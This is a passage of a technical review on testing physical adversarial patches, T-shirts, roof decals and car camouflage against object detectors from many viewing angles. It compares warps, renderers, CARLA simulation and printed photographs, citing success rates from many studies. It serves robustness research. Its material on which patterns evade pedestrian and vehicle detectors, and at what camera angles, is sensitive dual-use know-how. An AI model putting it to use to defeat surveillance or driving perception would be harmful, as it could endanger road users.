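Suppose a detector finds 95% of people from the front but only 60% from a 60° angle, and that at either angle a patch hides a fifth of the people the detector would otherwise find. A tester who warps the patch but keeps the frontal photographs will measure a miss rate of 24%, because the detector misses 5% of people without the patch and the patch hides another 19%. In real photographs from 60°, the miss rate will be 52%, because the detector misses 40% without the patch and the patch hides another 12%. The attack gain is smaller in the real photographs, 12 points against 19,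 but the total miss rate is more than twice as high. A tester who compares only the miss rates would therefore think that the warp test had badly understated the patch's effect.

In their digital test, Xu and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by counting a frame as a success only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial T-shirt and found the person in ordinary clothes. This excludes frames too dark or blurred for the detector to find anyone, but not failures caused by the wearer's own pose or angle, because the other person may be facing a different way.

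Covering part of an object can also make a detector miss it, whatever the pattern on the cover. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studied flat decals for vehicle roofs, seen from almost directly above. It compared every decal with a control of the same size and found that much of the raw success against detectors came from applying any object at all. After subtracting the control, the effect was at most 2.6 percentage points on each of the four detectors.

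A weak detector has the opposite effect on an attack that creates a false object. A detector that is poor at recognising real stop signs from the side is also less likely to report a stop sign when shown a patch from that angle. Detector weakness therefore can't explain why some *AngleRoCL* patches did better in print than in simulation. The table shows average success over all angles and five detectors. MAGIC, like NDDA, makes patches with an image generator. The patch in the first row was optimised pixel by pixel.

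| Patches | Simulated, ±90° | Printed, ±70° |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-optimised | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| NDDA | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| MAGIC | 26.3% | 22.7% |
| NDDA with AngleRoCL | 36.0% | 51.8% |
| MAGIC with AngleRoCL | 32.5% | 65.9% |

The wider range of angles in the simulation explains some of the difference. If the last row's patches never worked beyond 70°, their simulated average over ±70° would be 41.8%, still 24 points below the printed result. The simulation and the printed test also rank MAGIC and NDDA in opposite orders, both with and without AngleRoCL. In the simulation, MAGIC is ahead without AngleRoCL and behind with it.

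The two tests weren't matched, so the warp may not explain why their rankings differ. The simulation used six backgrounds and 100 patches for each of the four generator-based methods, while the printed test used one road and 25 selected patches for each of these methods. Even so, anyone choosing a method by its simulated average would have picked the one that came second in print.

### Real patches measured by angle

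*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* uses a protocol with a screen and cardboard cut-outs that controls many of these factors at once. The team placed six cut-outs in a laboratory with fixed lighting and varied the distance from 2 to 9 m and the angle by up to 20° vertically and 45° sideways. They took the detector's highest score in each frame, then averaged these scores for each patch. A black screen and random noise served as controls.

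This compares patches much more fairly than filming volunteers, who never stand in quite the same way twice. But the cut-out and the screen in front of it are both flat, so turning them produces almost exactly the change that a perspective warp describes, without self-occlusion or creases. The screen also produces its own light, so the test leaves out the shading of a printed patch and most of the effect of room lighting on its colours. The patches that kept working at the steepest angles might therefore fail on a shirt.

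In less encouraging tests with real people, the team compared one of its own patches with an earlier one while the wearers turned, moved around and stretched out their limbs. Both patches had some success but failed in most of the positions tested. The frames for the two patches only roughly match, so these tests can't show which patch was better.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* used printed patches on real people but covered a much narrower range of angles. Its 180 trials were all at −30°, 0° or 30°, and from 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m. At 30°, foreshortening is slight, and even on a cylinder with a radius of 0.15 m, a patch as wide as the one in the study would remain in view. The acceptable results at 30° are therefore weak evidence about steeper angles, where self-occlusion begins. The paper calls 1.5 m "far-range", although many surveillance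 cameras are much farther from the people they record. It also doesn't report, for each angle, how often the detector missed people without a patch, so readers can't calculate the attack gain.

Flat, rigid targets avoid several of these problems. *The Outline of Deception* used photographs of printed traffic signs, which could neither fold nor hide part of themselves, and found similar success across angles. The researchers also cropped the photographs to the sign, which removed most of the background. The patches succeeded close to 80% of the time against the model they were designed for.

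Even a printed test may not settle whether a simulation is right. Shrestha and colleagues printed their roof decals and detected no effect in the photographs, but their test was so small that the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result is consistent both with a decal that doesn't work and with one that works as predicted.

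## What do three-dimensional rendering and simulators add?

A renderer uses a three-dimensional model of an object to calculate the picture a camera would take of it from any position. It can include the self-occlusion, shading and new sides of the object that a flat warp leaves out. But the tester has to supply the object's shape and materials, and the lighting, and mistakes in any of these will affect the score.

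### From texture to picture

A renderer wraps the attacker's pattern around the object as a texture, which is a flat image. A UV map records which point of the texture belongs at each point of the surface. To draw a pixel, the renderer finds where the line of sight through that pixel first meets the object, looks up the texture's colour there and adjusts it for the lighting.

Athalye and colleagues point out that once the pose, lighting and other settings are fixed, a simple renderer reduces to the same kind of formula as a two-dimensional warp:

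$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

As before, the matrix holds the weights that turn the pattern's pixels $x$ into picture pixels, and $b$ is everything else in the picture, such as the background. Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a turtle's shell, so that 50% of it shows one texture pixel, 20% shows the neighbouring one and 30% shows a wall with a brightness of 0.8. Its value is

$$0.5\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 + 0.24$$

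The object's shape now helps determine the weights. Texture on the far side of the object has a weight of zero in every pixel, which is how the formula represents self-occlusion. Halving the light on a matte surface halves its weights, and glare would add to $b$. The formula is no longer exact where the camera overexposes, because a pixel can't get brighter than white.

Moving the camera or the object changes $M$ and $b$, so the software must recompute both for every new pose. Athalye's team modified a renderer to output which point of the texture appears at each pixel, and built $M$ from that. Because new poses were slow to compute, each batch of 40 views reused up to 80% of the previous batch. Otherwise, Expectation over Transformation works as it does for warps. Transcender-MC, described earlier, extended the rendered version to three cameras at once.

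### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on ten three-dimensional models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi. They chose 20 random target labels for each model, which gave 200 adversarial objects, and rendered each one in 100 random poses. The objects could face any direction, but the camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units and the backgrounds were plain colours.

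They then made two real objects with a colour 3D printer, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. For these, the optimisation also varied the lighting, camera noise and colour errors, because colours differed from one print to the next. They took 100 photographs of each object.

| | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
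| 200 rendered objects (average) | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the attack caused all of the errors. These errors were strong evidence that a physical attack can survive a change of viewpoint.

The paper gives no simulated success rates for the two textures that the team printed, so we can't compare simulation with photographs for either object. The 83.4% is an average over ten models and 200 textures, and its closeness to the 82% doesn't show that rendering predicts photographs almost perfectly. Success rates for the rendered objects also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. If the baseball's texture had also scored 59% in simulation, it would have been only about 1.1 standard deviations below the average. The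 simulation's error for the baseball could therefore be zero or 30 percentage points.

Taking more photographs of the same two objects wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't show how the error varies between objects. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average success of printed objects, calculated from the two success rates of 82% and 59%, extends below 0% and above 100%. The viewpoints also differed from those in the simulation. Someone walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and Athalye and colleagues avoid calling these viewpoints random. A photographer who took more pictures of the side where the attack is weaker would get a lower success rate with the same object.

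### Driving simulators as test beds

Athalye's renderer drew a single object in front of a plain background, while a driving simulator adds a street. Many researchers use CARLA, which is open-source and includes towns, traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studies pedestrians wearing adversarial T-shirts, used CARLA because a real attack would be expensive and could endanger the pedestrians. The team added the adversarial patch to the textures of the simulated clothes, so the simulator drew it as part of each shirt.

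The main advantage is control over the views. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested patterned cars from eight elevation angles and every 2° around the vehicle, for a total of 1,440 directions. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) simulated a car approaching a patch from 10 m to 2 m and separately varied seven factors, including lighting, rain and fog. A tester can repeat such a drive exactly, with and without the patch, which isolates the patch's effect.

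*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* used 20 test locations, four kinds of daylight, eight distances from 5 to 40 m, six camera elevations and 36 directions around the car. All combinations of these settings would make 138,240 views. Most earlier camouflages did worst from the side at a low elevation, a weakness that warping a flat patch couldn't reveal. The team attributes it partly to the larger area of the car without any pattern.

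But CARLA's scenes don't correspond to any particular real place. *AdvScene* notes that people build a simulator's geometry, textures and objects by hand, so they may not match the site where a camera will operate. The materials are also approximations, so a simulated car door may have the right shape while its paint reflects the sky differently from real paint.

Some tests don't make full use of the simulator's lighting either. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), researchers often render the scene with a coloured placeholder, like a green screen, and paste the patch over it afterwards. Unless they adjust the patch's colours, it won't match the light and weather in the rest of the picture. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that CARLA's daylight washed out the patches' colours and made the patches hard to optimise, so the researchers removed the realistic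 lighting effects. This made the attack easier to study, but real sunlight might also wash out a printed patch.

Patches that work when overlaid on images can fail completely in the real world. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), such patches had a success rate of zero on real screens. The simulated patches looked sharper and had clearer colours than the ones on screen.

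Detectors also have trouble with simulated pictures. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* found that its target models did much worse on CARLA images than in their published results. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the same problem with YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and retrained both on CARLA images before testing any attacks. Retraining restores a sensible baseline, but the tester then attacks a different detector from the one that runs on real photographs.

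Unusual camera angles make this worse. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that the accuracy of an unattacked detector fell rapidly once the camera was more than 45° above the horizontal. From the top, the detector labelled the car a cell phone. The paper therefore excludes views above 45° from its tests, which avoids counting those errors as successful attacks but leaves the attack's effect at those angles unknown.

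### The same patterns in a simulator and in photographs

The most direct check is to put the same pattern on a simulated car and a physical one. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* did this with a 1:18 scale model covered in printed film. An attack counted as a success if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Detectors | CARLA | Photographs | Difference |
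|---|---|---|---|
| Those used to make the pattern | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 points |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 points |
| Other vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 points |

The team attributes the drop of about 10 points mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places where they took the photographs. The similar drops for all three groups are limited evidence that the simulator is dependable apart from a slight overestimate, because each figure is an average over many views and large errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the warp in *AdvScene*. The paper doesn't compare matching views or give the miss rate for an ordinary car in the photographs.

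Results for individual detectors are much less reassuring. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* also tested one pattern in both settings, against six detectors. The team made the pattern using Faster R-CNN, stuck a printed copy to a 1:20 model car on a turntable, and filmed the car with a fixed camera. The last column below gives the relative fall in detection, the closest available counterpart to the simulated success rate.

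| Detector | Success in CARLA | Ordinary model car detected | Patterned model car detected | Relative fall in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 81.8% | 9.1% | 89% |
| YOLOv3 | 83.1% | 62.5% | 1.1% | 98% |
| SSD | 87.2% | 84.1% | 70.5% | 16% |
| DETR | 84.1% | 80.7% | 20.5% | 75% |
| DINO | 99.2% | 58.0% | 12.5% | 78% |
| DDQ | 98.3% | 78.4% | 14.8% | 81% |

Success rates in CARLA were almost exactly right for Faster R-CNN, about 15 points too low for YOLOv3 and 71 points too high for SSD. A more natural-looking version of the pattern had a success rate of 85.4% against SSD in CARLA, but it made no difference to how often SSD detected the filmed car. Testing only Faster R-CNN would not have revealed these errors.

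The CARLA images included elevations from 5° to 45°, while the filmed results are for 0° and 20°. The filmed percentages are all consistent with a total of 88 frames, so the team probably scored a sample of the video. With so few frames of a single model car, the exact errors are uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain the SSD result.

A simulator that gets success rates wrong could still rank patterns correctly. Eight patterns, including one of random noise, appear in both of the team's tests. For Faster R-CNN, the rank correlation between the simulated and filmed results is about 0.95, so the two rankings are nearly the same. For DINO, the correlation is only about 0.34, and the pattern that worked best on film came fifth in CARLA.

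Small errors in the texture map can also greatly weaken the attack. When the team skipped a correction to the UV map, the printed pattern had slight distortions that are hard to see, and YOLOv3 detected the car in 79.5% of frames instead of 1.1%.

*R-PGA* (2026) found a gap of more than 10 points between simulation and photographs for a pattern made against YOLOv3. The detector's average precision was 0.02 in CARLA but 0.28 in photographs of a 1:24 model car. The pattern still had a strong effect in the photographs, since average precision was 0.91 for the model car without it. The photographs were taken from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m for a full-size car.

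The team took about 1,200 photographs of each camouflage, and their results show why control over lighting is useful. Lower figures mean a more effective pattern:

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

GCAC and ACTIVE appear equally effective in normal light, but GCAC loses most of its effect in low light. Someone who photographed both only in normal light would have missed the difference. A simulator makes it easy to vary the light, though its results could be wrong if it models the light incorrectly.

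Results from model cars may not carry over to full-size ones, which have different paint and stand in outdoor light. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* avoids this problem by putting its printed camouflage on a full-size Audi. It counts an attack as successful only if the detector found the car in its normal paint and missed it in the camouflage.

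Earlier tests of driving software had broadly similar results. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared self-driving models in a simulator and in a physical environment, and found that nearly 60% of the test configurations carried over. Adversarial attacks were less effective in the physical environment. The researchers suggest that a simulator's clean images are easier to attack because their pixel values are more predictable.

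### Rendered pedestrians seen from above

Surveillance cameras often film people from above, from a pole or a building, but photographing a pattern from directly overhead is awkward. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, rendered these views instead. They wrapped each pattern around a three-dimensional garment, posed the person wearing it, rendered the result and pasted it onto a background photograph. Because the software models the body, a raised arm can hide part of the shirt.

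To test steep angles, they moved a virtual camera in an arc 10 m from the person. The camera is level with the person and in front at a pitch of 0°, directly overhead at 90°, and level again but behind at 180°. They randomly varied the brightness and grouped the results into 10° bins.

Most of the patterns Huang and colleagues compared weakened sharply beyond 60°. Their own pattern succeeded nearly 100% of the time up to 60° but only about 57% of the time from 80° to 90°. Patterns the paper describes as covering the whole garment still succeeded more than about 75% of the time there. Huang and colleagues explain that the head and upper body hide the most effective part of their pattern, which is on the torso, while a uniform pattern remains visible on the shoulders. A perspective warp would have shrunk a chest patch to at most 17% of its height at those angles, but it would not have shown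 the head blocking the patch or a pattern on the shoulders.

These success rates need a control, because detectors often miss people seen from above. The paper's discussion of the sweep compares the attacks only with one another, so it's unclear how much of the 75% comes from the patterns. The team did test plain garments from more ordinary angles, where YOLOv2 missed 17% of people in white clothes and 90% of those in the team's pattern.

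Another simulated test in the same paper gave much lower success rates. Huang and colleagues used the PADetBench benchmark to generate pictures at a fixed pitch of 60°, from 8 to 12 m away and in five kinds of weather. In sunshine, the five versions of their pattern succeeded between 29% and 46% of the time, below the worst bin in the sweep. The tests may have used different detectors, and the team blames bright reflections for the weak results in sunshine. Still, a difference this large means that a rendered success rate depends on the simulation as well as the pattern.

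Fog raised the raw success rate of one version from 35% to 69%, but even without the pattern, the detector missed 26% of people in fog, compared with 6% in sunshine. Subtracting those misses leaves an attack gain of 43 percentage points in fog, up from only 29 in sunshine.

The team also printed the clothing and photographed people wearing it. The version made against YOLOv5 succeeded in 74.8% of 525 photographs, about 15 percentage points below its rate in what appear to be the corresponding rendered tests. The outdoor camera was 5 m high and the subjects were 5 to 30 m away, so the pitch ranged from about 9.5° to 45°. The outdoor photographs therefore can't confirm the decline beyond 60° or the advantage of whole-garment patterns near the vertical.

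Huang and colleagues nevertheless advise operators that cameras tilted down by more than 45° are naturally resistant to patterns on the torso. Their sweep doesn't support that threshold, because their pattern still worked almost perfectly at 60°. It supports a limit closer to 80°, though whole-garment patterns did better at that angle.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares ways to test a pattern from several viewpoints. "Reconstruction" means rebuilding a real scene from photographs, as *AdvScene* did with 3D Gaussian splatting. The costs are relative, and the errors come from particular experiments, so they may differ for another pattern or detector.

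| Method | Cost | What the tester controls | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective warp | Lowest. Needs a flat pattern and a camera position or four matching points. | View angle and distance, plus any colour changes the tester adds | Omits self-occlusion, folds, changing shadows and moving glare. Usually overstates success, but can understate it at steep angles. |
| Renderer | Moderate. Needs a three-dimensional model, a UV map and materials. | Camera position, the object's pose and simple lighting | Wrong shapes, materials or texture maps. The object may not match the light in its background. |
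| Driving simulator | High to set up, low for each extra view | The camera's whole path, traffic, weather and daylight | Scenes match no particular real place, and detectors may do worse on them. In one comparison, success was between 15 points too low and 71 too high. |
| Reconstruction | High for each scene, low for each extra view | Camera position within the part of the scene that the photographs cover | Within about 5 points of photographed success up to 3 m, but 15 to 17 points too high beyond that. Usually keeps the original lighting. |
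| Photography of a printed pattern | Highest for each view. Needs printing, travel and staging. | Camera, print and position, but weather and daylight only by waiting | Small samples, uneven coverage of angles, and results tied to one printer and camera |
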